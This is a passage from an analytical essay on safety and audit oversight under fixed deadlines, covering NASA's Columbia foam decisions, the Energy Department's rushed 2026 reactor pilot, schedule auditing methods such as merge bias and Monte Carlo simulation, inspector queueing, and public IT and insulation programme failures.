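Linda Ham, who later led the team managing Columbia's last mission, attended that review and didn't question the argument. Five days after Columbia's launch, with the shuttle still in orbit, she wrote to the programme manager that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that most of her questions about the strike were about its implications for the next flight.

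Before Columbia's last launch, NASA knew of four flights that had lost bipod foam, and all four had landed safely. That record could not rule out a 50% chance of disaster each time, because even at those odds all four flights would land safely about 6% of the time.

It's hard to say how much the Node 2 date contributed to the accident, because Columbia wasn't flying to the station and NASA had been accepting foam damage for two decades. The board concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the strikes on Atlantis and Columbia. We think the timing of the October decision is the best evidence of this influence, because classifying the Atlantis strike as an In-Flight Anomaly could have delayed the next launch just as the schedule ran out of margin.

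### Three reactors by the Fourth of July

NASA's standards for foam loosened over many years, but the US Energy Department rewrote its nuclear safety rules in a few months, after President Trump had set a date for new reactors to start. On 23 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). It required the Energy Secretary to approve at least three reactors in a new pilot programme, with the goal that each would reach criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday.

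Companies normally need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent regulator, to run a commercial reactor. The Energy Department has long overseen its own research reactors. The order extended this authority to private test reactors by treating them as research, provided the department had sufficient control over them and they produced no commercial electricity. These reactors could then start with the department's authorisation instead of an NRC licence. According to Exchange Monitor's *Up to 4 pilot reactors to go critical by July*, the NRC took part as an observer and lent 12 employees to the effort.

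Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) reports that the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies in August 2025, and that the companies agreed to pay for everything themselves. The schedule was extremely tight, because constructing a research reactor typically takes at least two years.

Over the autumn and winter, the department rewrote its internal orders, which cover almost every aspect of a reactor's operation. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, reported that the new versions were more than 750 pages shorter and only about a third of the original length. Among other changes, the department:

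- dropped the rule that operators must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit
- no longer required a designated engineer for each critical safety system
- replaced seven security directives of more than 500 pages with one of 23 pages
- changed its wording on most radioactive discharges into public sewers from "prohibited" to "should be avoided"
- raised the dose a worker can receive before an official accident investigation must begin.

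The department shared these orders with the companies but did not publish them until a month after NPR, the American public radio network, revealed that they existed. Unlike a federal regulation, an order can change without public comment.

Shortening the rules doesn't necessarily make them worse. Brumfiel quotes Kathryn Huff, who led the department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, as saying that operators had sometimes applied the low-dose rule beyond what was reasonable. But she described the changes as a clear loosening and wanted the public to discuss them. In January 2026, the Energy Secretary approved dropping the low-dose rule, although the department seems to have begun removing it from the new orders the previous August. The department says safety is its top priority.

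### The stages of review

According to Freedom Bunker, a company in the programme passes through five stages. The first two are a partnership agreement and a nuclear safety design agreement. The department then reviews a preliminary safety analysis, followed by a final one detailing how the company will run the reactor safely. The last stage is a readiness review of the finished reactor and its operators.

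The Department of Energy's *EM Specialists Help DOE Achieve Criticality Milestones for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes the readiness reviews. Teams read documents, interviewed staff on site, watched them demonstrate procedures and wrote a report with a recommendation. Another official then decided whether to authorise the start. The teams divided problems into "pre-start" and "post-start" findings. A post-start finding works rather like a waiver, since the reactor can start before the problem is fixed. That's reasonable for a missing label but not for a faulty shutdown system, so the value of the review depends on how the team sorts its findings.

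About 30 department experts and a dozen borrowed from the NRC reviewed the 11 designs, according to Brumfiel. That is fewer than four people per design if each worked on only one. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the department's nuclear office had also asked universities for volunteers to help speed up the safety reviews.

Four reactors reached criticality in time, as the Department of Energy (2026) announced on 6 July:

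| Reactor | Company | Place | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Utah San Rafael Energy Lab | 18 June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July |

The department counted all four towards the goal, but the executive order had called for a programme "outside the National Laboratories". On a literal reading, only Ward 250 qualified, because the others were at laboratories. Unity also entered through a successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, which selected it in April 2026.

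Individual projects could be late, because the goal required only three of the 11 to finish in time. If each project independently had only a 30% chance of doing so, there was about a 69% chance that at least three would. Several companies let the date pass, including Radiant, which was still in its readiness review in November 2026. The department's staff could not do the same, because they had to approve at least three reactors in time, whichever companies finished first.

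### What a zero-power test shows

A chain reaction depends on k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before. After 100 generations, the number of neutrons falls to 37% of its starting value if k is 0.99 and grows to 2.7 times that value if k is 1.01. A reactor is critical when k equals 1 and the reaction holds steady, as Patel (2026) explains in *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*.

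A reactor can be critical at almost any power. One watt of heat takes about 30 billion fissions a second, and a zero-power test runs at such low power that there is very little heat to remove. The test can show that the fuel sustains a reaction, that the controls can hold it steady, and that the designers' physics calculations are about right. The company also learns how to obtain fuel, build a reactor and take it through a safety review.

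A zero-power test can't show that a reactor will stay cool. Nuclear News (2026) noted that Mark-0 had no systems for removing heat or converting it into electricity. Its test couldn't show how such systems would work, or what months of heat and radiation would do to the fuel. A power reactor that has been running for a long time also keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of full power, whereas a reactor produces almost none after a zero-power test.

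The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the Mark-0 test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". The evidence supports this claim only for operation at zero power. The department added that commercial versions would need further tests and an NRC licence. Freedom Bunker reports that Antares has since dismantled Mark-0 and intends to operate a successor, Mark-1, for six months at full electrical power in 2027.

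At least one of the four companies went beyond zero power. According to Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026), Valar was producing tens of kilowatts of heat by late June, from a reactor designed for 250 kilowatts.

### The argument over the programme

Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations". He argues that the new rules discard lessons the industry learned over decades. He also warns against treating a working test reactor as evidence that a power reactor would be safe.

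Critics also object that the department responsible for promoting the reactors was authorising them. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s, when Congress separated the two roles. The NRC began work as an independent regulator in 1975. The pilot combined the roles again. The executive order gave each applicant a team to help speed up its application, and every team member reported directly to the Energy Secretary. A department lawyer told companies in June 2025, "Our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier."

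In August 2025, three members of a House committee wrote to the Energy Secretary about the NRC's independence. They feared that his staff had "broken the firewall" between the department and the regulator, as Nuclear News reported in *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance explains that if NRC reviewers on loan to the department disagree with its conclusions, the dispute goes through the department's procedure instead of the NRC's, although it can be raised again when a company applies for a commercial licence.

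Supporters reply that companies build test reactors to get the evidence that critics want. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that nuclear developers have too often skipped prototypes and gone straight to expensive commercial plants. They then discovered each problem when it cost the most to fix, as happened several times during construction of two large reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. Even a small test reactor makes a company deal with suppliers, operators and a real safety review. The article admits that the Fourth of July was chosen for effect, but credits the deadline with pushing some developers to build much faster.

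This is a good argument for testing small reactors before large ones, and even for a lighter review of some tests. A reactor that makes hardly any heat creates few radioactive products, so an accident would usually release much less than one at a power plant. But the department is using the same rewritten orders to review reactors that will run at full power. Radiant's 1-megawatt reactor, for example, is due to run for the equivalent of 60 days at full power. The low hazard of a zero-power test is weak evidence that the orders are suitable for a reactor like Radiant's.

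An NRC rule, described in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, also now lets companies reuse data from Energy Department tests when they apply for commercial licences. The NRC says that it will still review each application independently and that its safety requirements haven't changed. The pilot could provide better evidence for those reviews than paper designs alone, but if the NRC treats the department's approval as a substitute for its own checks, a quick review of a small test could influence the approval of a much larger plant.

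### What meeting the date can prove

Between January and late November 2026, seven new American microreactors reached criticality, two of them through a separate research centre in Nevada. The department also kept some controls in place after a reactor first started. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo's Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026) reports that one reactor in the programme reached criticality in August but cleared its final operations hold point only in time for a November announcement.

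Neither the department's inspector general nor GAO appears to have published an audit of the pilot's safety reviews since July. The inspector general's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Department's Oversight of Demonstration and Deployment Projects* (2026), published in March, concerns an earlier reactor project that ended in 2023. A September GAO report is about the NRC's staffing. No accident at the four reactors appears to have been publicly reported either, but the department now has a higher threshold for investigating accidents, so this is less reassuring than it would have been under the old rules.

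Meeting a deadline does not by itself show whether the checking was adequate. Even if all four reactors started without an accident, that could not rule out a 50% chance of an accident at each start, just as four safe landings could not rule out the same risk on each shuttle flight. A zero-power test of a reactor without a cooling system also would not expose weaknesses in one. The readiness reviews would be better evidence, particularly if they showed which problems the department allowed to remain unresolved until after the start.

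## How auditors follow a project that cannot be late

In the payroll project, the builders hand over a complete system in late February, five weeks before the launch. Suppose the national audit office starts an audit that week and needs eight months to plan it, gather evidence, hear the department's reply and publish. Its report comes out in late October, nearly seven months after the launch. To publish by the end of February, the auditors would have had to start at the end of the previous June, when the builders were six months from their planned finish and there was little to test.

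Auditors can't easily work much faster, because they must be able to defend every finding. The Provincial Auditor of Saskatchewan's *2025 Report* (2025) includes an audit of how a ministry monitored government IT projects in the year to March 2025. The auditors agreed their criteria with the ministry, read its procedures, interviewed its staff and tested four projects in detail. They were still checking one project's reports in July.

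A report that arrives after the launch can still help later projects. Vermont's state auditor reviewed six IT projects and found that five were over budget or postponed, according to Government Technology's *Vermont CIO Acknowledges Audit Findings, Agency Progress*. Vermont Business Magazine's *Legislative Session Observations, Part II* (2025) reports that the auditor's office later pressed for more accurate reports on such projects, and that a 2025 law required them.

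It can also help the same project if the launch has several phases. Missouri switched on the first part of a new accounting system in the summer of 2024. KRCU's *Missouri Lawmakers Told Cost is Unknown to Fix Problem-Plagued Financial System* (2026) reports that the state put two later phases on hold after a consultant described the problems with the first. By then the state had spent about $110 million of the $250 million set aside.

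### When to look, and at what

Reviewers who want to influence a launch have to look earlier, usually with less evidence. The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What reviewers examine | What they produce | When it arrives | Can it stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact audit | Final costs, test records, users' experience | Public findings and recommendations | Months or years after launch | No, though it may stop later phases |
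| Audit during delivery | Current plans, invoices, progress reports, interviews | Findings for legislators or a board | While the plan can still change | Only if someone acts on it, for example by withholding money |
| Stage-gate review | Evidence that one stage of work is complete | Advice to continue, change course or stop | Before the next stage | Yes, if the project needs a pass to continue |
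| Readiness review | The finished system, test results, staff at work | A list of problems to fix before or after launch | In the last weeks | Yes, if the official who authorises the launch acts on it |
| Independent verification and validation | Requirements, designs, code and the reviewers' own tests | Defects and test results | Throughout the project | Only if the rules or contract require the reviewers' agreement |

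A readiness review shows the real system most clearly, but it may reveal a problem that takes two months to fix only two weeks before the launch. Independent testers can start with the designs and find some faults much earlier, but they can't test the whole system until the builders finish it.

A year before the launch, an auditor can examine the schedule even though the system isn't finished. If the schedule is unrealistic, the testers will probably lose time later, and the auditor can warn the department while it can still act.

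### How to audit a schedule

GAO's guide sets out ten best practices for schedules, which an auditor can use as a series of checks. The auditor first checks whether the schedule lists all the work. GAO found that the original schedule for a new Veterans Affairs medical centre in Las Vegas left out the commissioning of the overall system. When a schedule leaves out the final test, the project can seem to have enough time until someone has to do the test.

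Auditors next check the links between activities. Testing the full payroll should depend on finishing it, so that if building slips by eight weeks, the scheduling software moves the start of testing by eight weeks too. If the planner has instead typed in 1 January as the start date, the schedule will still show testing starting then, even if the system isn't finished.

Bad links can also make a tight schedule look relaxed. In an American air traffic project, GAO found that 325 of the 481 remaining activities had more than 1,000 days of float. The planners had linked many of them to a final milestone, which they had set to start no earlier than 1 July 2016. According to the schedule, the "test and deploy" activity could slip by 1,280 days without delaying the project.

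With the links in place, the auditor can trace the critical path from today to the launch. The auditor can check it by adding ten days to a task on that path and seeing whether the finish date moves. If it doesn't, a link is missing, the path isn't the critical one, or someone has locked the finish date.

The auditor then questions any activity with negative float, as GAO instructs. GAO also tells managers to forecast a later finish if they can't recover the time. On a project with a fixed date, the auditor should ask where the recovered time will come from. The payroll managers could eliminate the negative float just by halving the tests.

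### The chance that everything is ready

Even a schedule with correct links gives a single finish date, which is usually too optimistic. Suppose the final payroll test can't start until three separate tasks are complete: the programmers finish the software, a second team transfers the staff records, and a third trains the pay clerks. Each task has an 80% chance of finishing on time, and the three are independent. The chance that all three finish on time is:

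0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%

Each team leader can honestly report that their task will probably be on time, even though the test has only an even chance of starting on time. For an 80% chance that all three tasks are ready, each would need about a 93% chance. GAO calls this problem merge bias and describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 activities leading directly into it. If each activity had a 99% chance of being on time, and all were independent, the chance that all 57 would be on time would be only 56%.

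The three payroll tasks may not be independent. If the same staff shortage would delay all of them or none of them, the chance that all three finish on time is 80%. If rescuing one task always takes people from another, so that no two are ever late together, the chance falls to 40%. An auditor therefore needs to know why a task might be late as well as how likely that is.

It also matters how late each task might be. Suppose a test can't start until three independent tasks are finished, and each has an 80% chance of being on time, a 15% chance of being two weeks late and a 5% chance of being six weeks late. Each task is 0.6 weeks late on average, but the test starts about 1.5 weeks late on average because it has to wait for the slowest task. If the plan had two spare weeks before the test, the chance of starting by the planned date would rise from 51% to 86%.

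A real schedule has thousands of tasks, so analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation. They ask people who know the work for the shortest, most likely and longest time each task could take. In GAO's example of building a house, the estimates for putting up drywall are 3, 4 and 6 days. A computer picks a random duration for every task, works out the finish date, and repeats this thousands of times. The house was scheduled to be finished on 10 February, but the simulation showed a 7% chance of meeting that date. To be 70% sure of finishing on time, the builder would have to promise 2 March.

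Analysts can also give the computer a list of specific risks, each with a probability and an effect on certain tasks. The results show which risks most threaten the date, so managers know which to address first.

The simulation's accuracy depends on the estimates, and people may hesitate to give pessimistic ones in front of their boss. GAO therefore recommends anonymous interviews with nobody in authority in the room. It wants analysts to speak to junior staff as well as managers, which also lets testers report their doubts directly instead of through layers of management that might soften them.

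At the Las Vegas medical centre, the project executive had identified 22 risks. GAO interviewed 14 experts and found 11 more. After merging some and dropping others, it put 20 into a simulation of the schedule's 6,098 activities. The deadline was 29 August 2011, but the simulation gave less than a 1% chance of finishing even by 20 October. GAO advised the department to expect the work to finish between 1 March and 17 May 2012.

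The department accepted the work on 14 December 2011, between three and four months late. GAO had correctly warned two years earlier that the project would miss the deadline, but it was too pessimistic about the delay. The actual date fell among the earliest 10% of its simulated dates. The simulation assumed that managers would take no further steps to reduce the risks, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean the method was wrong.

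When the launch date can't move, we think auditors should use the simulation to estimate the chance that the payroll system's testers will get the ten weeks they need. This is more useful than the chance of going live on 1 April, which may well be 95% because the department can always launch the system half-tested. To estimate the testers' chance, the analyst should model testing at its full ten weeks, however late the build becomes.

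### Warning signs and the Saskatchewan audit

Auditors can learn a lot from ordinary progress reports, if they receive them. A nine-person office at the Saskatchewan ministry monitored 20 IT projects expected to cost about $40 million in total. By March 2025, eight were over budget, 12 were late, and 15 had at least one of these problems.

Clients were supposed to report every month, but they didn't do so consistently for two of the four projects the auditors tested. One of these projects was nine months late and the other at least two. One had tripled its expected cost after its scope grew, and the other had used its whole budget by February and still hadn't updated its forecast in July. The ministry sent monthly reminders but didn't routinely chase missing reports. Missing reports are reason enough for a quick phone call to the client, even though they don't prove that a project is in trouble.

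Another warning sign is spending that outpaces progress. One client began a $5.2 million project in October 2021 and planned to finish in August 2023. When the client cancelled it in November 2024, the project was about 40% complete and had used nearly 90% of its budget. At that rate, it would have cost about $11.7 million to complete in total. The Provincial Auditor of Saskatchewan suggests that software could flag any project where the percentage of work completed and the percentage of budget spent differ by more than a set amount.

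Auditors should also notice figures that make no sense. In all four projects, they found inconsistent data, such as a completion percentage that fell from one period to the next. An empty or nearly empty list of risks is suspicious too. One of the four projects reported no risks all year. On the Coast Guard ship, managers had identified only one risk for a schedule with 3,920 remaining activities.

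The central dashboard left out the largest project, a new finance and personnel system for the whole government. Its expected cost had risen from an approved $127.5 million to $260.6 million, and it was about two and a half years late. The project team reported to its own steering committee but didn't clearly show the gap between the original and revised launch dates. The project had 42 unresolved critical or high-priority risks and issues, some outstanding for over 700 days. The auditors concluded that the ministry's monitoring was effective except in five areas, which seems generous given that it didn't cover the largest project.

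As a fixed date gets closer, other signs show that the testing is under threat:

- Test phases overlap. If designers are still changing a screen while testers check it, the testers may have to start again. Some overlap is harmless when the parts are separate, but auditors should ask whether the original plan included it or a late build forced it.
- Float falls too quickly. A project with 30 days of float and ten months to go is in trouble if it uses six days a month, because the float will run out halfway.
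- Managers defer scope. Postponing a rarely used report may be sensible, but the managers of Canada's Phoenix system postponed functions that people needed to get the right pay.
- Severe defects stay open. If testers report 12 severe defects in January and 12 in March, the programmers may be fixing them only as fast as new ones appear. If the number falls sharply, the auditor should check that someone repaired the defects and didn't just reclassify them as minor.

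None of these signs gives the probability of a failed launch. They tell an auditor with limited time where to look.

### Birmingham's second attempt

Birmingham City Council, in England, set aside £19 million for the first phase of replacing its finance system with software from Oracle. The new system went live in 2022 and disrupted the council's finances so badly that the council decided to implement it again.

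The second attempt had a target of April 2026. In January, after testing and a readiness assessment, the council postponed the launch until at least the summer. It said that staff needed more time to adapt and that it wanted to be sure of paying people correctly. ServerNews' *Бирмингем снова отложил перезапуск печально известной ERP-системы Oracle Fusion*, a Russian report based on The Register's coverage, adds that independent reviewers were to check the programme at agreed points. Existing services would continue in the meantime, so the council could wait, unlike the payroll department, whose contract was expiring.

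At the end of January, councillors on the audit committee questioned the auditor, Grant Thornton. They heard that the launch was due in July but might slip to September, and that the forecast cost up to 2027/28 was £144 million. Computer Weekly's *Birmingham Oracle project* reports that Thomas Foster, a principal consultant at Grant Thornton, was worried about the quality of the data. The council had no well-established way to ensure that its records were ready to transfer, particularly in finance. He also warned that the programme and the wider council had too few people to meet its demands.

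Foster saw the delay as recognition of how much work remained. He advised the council to keep its controls "robust under pressure" and said that weakening them would be a greater risk than a further delay. The advice was useful because he gave it to councillors at least five months before the launch and said which of two bad outcomes to prefer. The programme director said that his team had set thresholds for defects. These are most useful when the team can't change them after seeing the test results.

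It isn't clear from public reports whether the system went live in July or September, or what state it was in, so we can't tell how much the advice helped. Grant Thornton's appearance before the committee can't explain the council's decision to drop the April date, because the council had already made it.

### Vermont's early warnings

In May 2022, Vermont signed a ten-year, $28.9 million contract with Workday, a business software company, to replace five systems that handled budgets, personnel, accounts and the finances of two departments.

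Two independent reviews reached legislators in November 2024. Plante Moran (2024), a consulting firm, found that the state was paying a normal market price for installation but was about $28 million short of what it needed. Gauvin (2024), an IT consultant working for the legislature, reported that the state had chosen Workday without first working out which of its requirements the software could meet. That same month, the legislature's technology committee voted to release $11.8 million for the finance part of the project (Gauvin, 2026).

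Denise Reilly-Hughes, the head of the state's digital agency, disagreed with the criticism and told legislators that the state had done "multiple gap analyses" (VTDigger, 2025). Reilly-Hughes (2025) later pointed to a workbook in which the project team recorded each gap and a plan for dealing with it. That October, Gauvin (2025) asked whether the team would have enough time to fix the gaps, since it would confirm them during the design phase, which ran into testing.

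In April the state postponed the autumn 2026 launch of its personnel system, including payroll, in favour of a single launch in 2028. According to Vermont Public's *Lawmakers scrutinize $70M state IT overhaul after Scott administration postpones key rollout* (2026), Reilly-Hughes said the parts depended on one another more than the project's leaders had expected, and called the new plan a sign of maturity. Gauvin, in *ERP Project Update* (2026), linked the change directly to the risks she had raised in 2024. One contract assumed the state knew its requirements while a second contractor was still documenting them, and neither contract made anyone responsible for closing the gaps.

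On 20 November 2026, legislators discussed a new audit in which auditors called Vermont's progress on its IT overhaul "unsatisfactory". *Vermont’s $80M IT overhaul pause lengthens as ‘shocking’ audit finds more concerns* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reported that the state would spend six more months preparing and the estimated cost had risen from $70 million to $80 million. The auditors said the state still couldn't answer crucial questions about the timeline, the cost and how the new system would work with the old ones.

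Vermont's reviewers first warned the state almost two years before the planned personnel launch, but the state took about 16 months to change course. It still did so before moving its payroll, and Phoenix shows what might have happened if it hadn't.

The single launch is risky because it gives managers no first phase to learn from and depends on all four remaining replacements being ready on time. Because of merge bias, that is less likely than any one of them being ready on time. Gauvin recorded the state's argument that separate launches would add complexity and probably lead to rework.

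### Can auditors get involved without causing harm?

Some people object that an auditor who gets involved during a project can no longer judge it fairly. Suppose an auditor tells the payroll department in January to buy a particular tool for transferring records. If the transfer fails, the auditor will have to criticise their own advice in October. Managers may also treat an auditor's silence as approval, and tell the minister that the auditors saw the plan and did not object.

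Auditors can avoid much of this by reporting problems and leaving the choice of solution to managers. For example, the finding "Nobody has tested pay for part-time staff" remains true whatever the department does next. It also helps if the auditor doesn't answer to the project. Gauvin worked for Vermont's legislature, so she could keep repeating her concerns while the agency disputed them. An audit office can also assign different staff to the final audit.

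This doesn't remove the problem completely. In Birmingham, a councillor asked how likely the council was to abandon the project. Foster said that 5% was a low estimate but that the programme was more likely to succeed. Councillors needed an answer, but Grant Thornton now had a forecast to defend. We think an early warning is worth this drawback, provided that the auditor publishes the evidence behind the forecast and lets others disagree with it.

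Another objection is that audits slow down a project that is already late, and they do take time from the people with the least to spare. If the payroll department's lead tester spends two days with auditors, that takes up 8% of the five-week testing window. The same two days in October would disrupt the project much less. Auditors can also rely mainly on documents the team already has. Gauvin (2025) based her October update on project documents, conversations with staff and the state's answers to questions.

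The direct cost of an audit or review is usually small. Plante Moran's review cost Vermont $50,000, or about 0.14% of the $36.2 million implementation budget. A full performance audit by the state auditor cost an average of $140,715 in 2025 (Hoffer, 2026, *2025 Performance Report*).

An audit may persuade managers to postpone the launch, which can be expensive. The Spokesman-Review's *A reboot of WA’s aging IT systems is getting reset* describes a Washington State agency that suspended a $292 million upgrade and later restarted it. The agency estimates that each hour its old systems are down costs $1.77 million. But an audit doesn't create the unfinished work, and managers need to know about that work to compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a bad launch.

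## What happens when there are too few inspectors

The payroll department's six testers could run a total of 60 tests a week, but they share one test copy of the system, which can handle only 40. Setting up a second test copy would let them run more tests, but hiring two more testers wouldn't.

Inspection capacity depends on people, skill, access and equipment, and whichever is scarcest sets the limit. A body with twenty inspectors may have only two who understand pension rules. Inspectors who know what to look for still can't check a building they can't enter, and an institute that tests AI models needs access from the developer.

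### How a queue builds up

Suppose a certifying body can finish 10 checks a month and receives an average of 8 requests a month. Some requests will still have to wait because they arrive unevenly. Three may come in on one day and none in the next fortnight, and the inspectors can't use a quiet fortnight to do checks that nobody has requested yet.

A standard formula gives the average time from the arrival of a request to the end of the check:

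average time to completion = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of checks the body can finish in a month, and λ is the average number of requests that arrive in a month. The formula can be derived from the average time, W, and the average number of unfinished requests, L. A new request waits for the L requests ahead of it and then for its own check, and each takes 1/μ of a month on average, so W = (L + 1)/μ. The number of unfinished requests is also the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request stays, so L = λW. Substituting λW for L in the first equation gives W = 1/(μ − λ).

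For a body that can finish 10 checks a month, the results are:

| Requests a month | Share of time the body is busy | Average number unfinished | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 6 days |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | Half a month |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 month |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 months |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 months |

If a team can do 10 checks a month, going from 8 requests a month to 9.5 adds 19% to the work but makes the average request take four times as long. Cutting the team's capacity also makes requests take longer. A budget office that sees inspectors idle one day in five might reduce capacity to 8.4 checks a month. With 8 requests a month, the average time would rise from half a month to two and a half.

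The formula assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, that the length of a check also varies at random, and that the team handles one request at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody gives up and that the queue has had time to settle. If every check took exactly the same time, the average time at 9.5 requests a month would be about one month instead of two. If ten inspectors worked separately and each took a month on average per check, it would be about 2.7 months. If 12 requests arrived each month, the backlog would grow by two every month and the queue would never settle.

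### Sixty requests before one deadline

The assumption of steady arrivals fails when applicants share a deadline. Suppose a law gives 60 public employers until 30 June to have their new payroll systems certified, and all 60 apply on 1 May. If the certifying body can finish 10 checks a month, it will finish 20 by the deadline and the last one at the end of October, four months late.

Over a year, the same body could finish 120 checks, twice as many as it needs to. If the 60 requests arrived at random through the year, each would take about six days. But an employer has little reason to apply early, because its builders may be late and a certificate from January may not cover changes made in April.

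By May, the body can delay some launches, check only a sample, make every check shallower or let somebody else do some of the work. To compare these, suppose that 6 of the 60 systems have a serious fault, that a full check catches such a fault 90% of the time, and that no system goes live with a fault that somebody has caught. The table gives the average number of faulty systems in use on 1 July:

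| Choice | What happens to the 60 systems | Faulty systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The body checks 20 fully and holds back 40 | 0.2 |
| Sampling | The body checks 20 at random and lets the other 40 go live | 4.2 |
| Shallower checks | The body spends a third of the usual time on each | 2.8 |
| Delegation | The body checks 20, and suppliers check 40 and catch half of the faults | 2.2 |

Delaying deployment maintains the quality of the checks, but 40 employers miss the deadline. If their old systems stop working on 30 June, thousands of people may go unpaid because of a delay to check for faults that most of the new systems don't have.

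Sampling provides no direct evidence about 40 of the systems, and there is an 8% chance that the sample includes none of the six faulty ones. A random sample still gives a rough idea of how common faults are, and the risk of an inspection may make suppliers more careful. The body could also choose the systems that look riskiest, if it has the information to identify them.

Shallower checks do better than sampling here because we have assumed, as in the Goel–Okumoto model of software testing, that the early part of a check is the most productive. Under that assumption, inspectors catch 54% of faults in a third of the usual time. But if they need that first third to read the documents and get access to the system, they will catch nothing, and all six faulty systems will go live. Each would carry the same certificate as a system that had passed a full check, unless the certificate recorded how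 much checking the body had done.

Suppliers know their own systems well, but delegating checks to them makes verification less independent because they want the systems to launch. On these figures, delegation is better than shallower checks only if suppliers catch more than about 35% of faults. The certifying body also has to spend some time checking the suppliers' work, which the table doesn't include.

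### Shorter checks of patents and restaurants

We can't measure how much inspectors miss when they have less time just by comparing long checks with short ones, because inspectors may spend longer on difficult cases. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used the promotion system at the US patent office to avoid this problem.

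Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. With each promotion, the office cuts the time it allows them by 10 to 15%, so examiners at the top get about half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's work before and after promotion, rather than comparing different examiners, who might be stricter or more lenient. Once promoted, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them.

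Frakes and Wasserman explain that a patent examiner without enough time may do a limited review and grant a patent that doesn't meet the standards. The likely reason is that the patent office presumes an application is valid. A team that launches a payroll system unless somebody can show that it will fail is following the same rule.

IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) gives figures based on 1.4 million patent applications. Senior examiners (grade GS-14) had a 29% higher grant rate than junior ones (GS-7). Frakes and Wasserman argued that doubling examination times would cut the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. We are less sure of the 19-point estimate, because doubling would give even more time to examiners who already have the most.

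A promotion may bring more authority and less supervision as well as less time, so the study may not isolate the effect of time. Frakes and Wasserman also assume that examiners with enough time usually make the right decision, and they infer from this that the extra patents are invalid. If junior examiners reject too many good applications, some of the extra patents are valid.

Inspectors may also check less carefully at the end of a long day. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections of restaurants and similar businesses. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations at each successive inspection in a day, and 5.07% fewer when an inspection risked keeping them past their usual finishing time. A further analysis suggested that citations didn't fall just because inspectors left the cleaner businesses until last.

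If these effects multiply, an inspector making a fourth visit that might run late would cite about 14% fewer violations than on a first visit. But few inspections came that late in the day. Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* lists 12,017 inspections, which averaged about 63 minutes, and roughly three-quarters were the inspector's first or second of the day.

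The results of one inspection also affected the next. Each extra violation at one business raised the number inspectors cited at the next by 1.51%. The published version of *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if this effect doubled and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared.

Tired people don't always become more lenient. Ibanez and Toffel cite a study of eight judges who grew more likely to refuse parole as they made more decisions in a day. Refusing parole keeps things as they are, but a food inspector has to do extra work to be strict. Judges, food inspectors and patent examiners may all tend to choose whatever takes the least effort. If so, a hurried checker will probably cause a delay at a hold point, but let a fault through at a meeting where the launch goes ahead unless somebody objects.

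We expect payroll testers to miss more when they have less time, as patent examiners seem to, but we can't apply the same percentages to them. Examiners and food inspectors make thousands of similar decisions, so researchers can measure small average differences. Drug reviewers, who also work under time limits, are closer to them in this respect than the testers of a single payroll system are. If the payroll testers find 5% fewer defects, the effect could be trivial, or the missed defects could include the one that leaves part-time staff unpaid.

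A project team has one advantage over a patent examiner, because it can list the tests it didn't run. An examiner who stops searching early may never know what another ten hours would have found.

### Australia's Home Insulation Program

In February 2009, during the global financial crisis, the Australian government announced that it would pay to insulate people's ceilings. It wanted to create jobs quickly and make 2.7 million homes more energy-efficient. The environment department preferred to spread the work over five years, partly because it was short of staff and had backlogs in other programmes. The government refused because the economy needed help sooner. The main phase began on 1 July 2009, although officials had only settled how it would work in early April.

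The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) later examined what went wrong. Its report, *Home Insulation Program*, describes how easy it was to become an installer. Until September, a company only had to have a valid business number and agree to a set of terms. More than 70% of the companies that ever registered had done so by then. The industry grew from about 200 firms to 10,834 registered ones. Newcomers could work without training if their supervisor had experience, a trade qualification or insulation training.

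The department planned to catch poor work through inspections and audits, but most didn't start until mid-August. Its compliance team had three staff in July and nine in August. Meanwhile, the government was paying installers directly, with no limit on how many claims each could make.

The department expected about 90,000 installations a month, but it made 1.16 million payments in 31 weeks, about 160,000 a month. Demand peaked at almost two and a half times the expected level. In September, the target for roof inspections was 400 a month, or about one for every 225 installations the department expected. In November and December, the target rose to 1,000 a week, which was less than 3% of the average number of payments per week.

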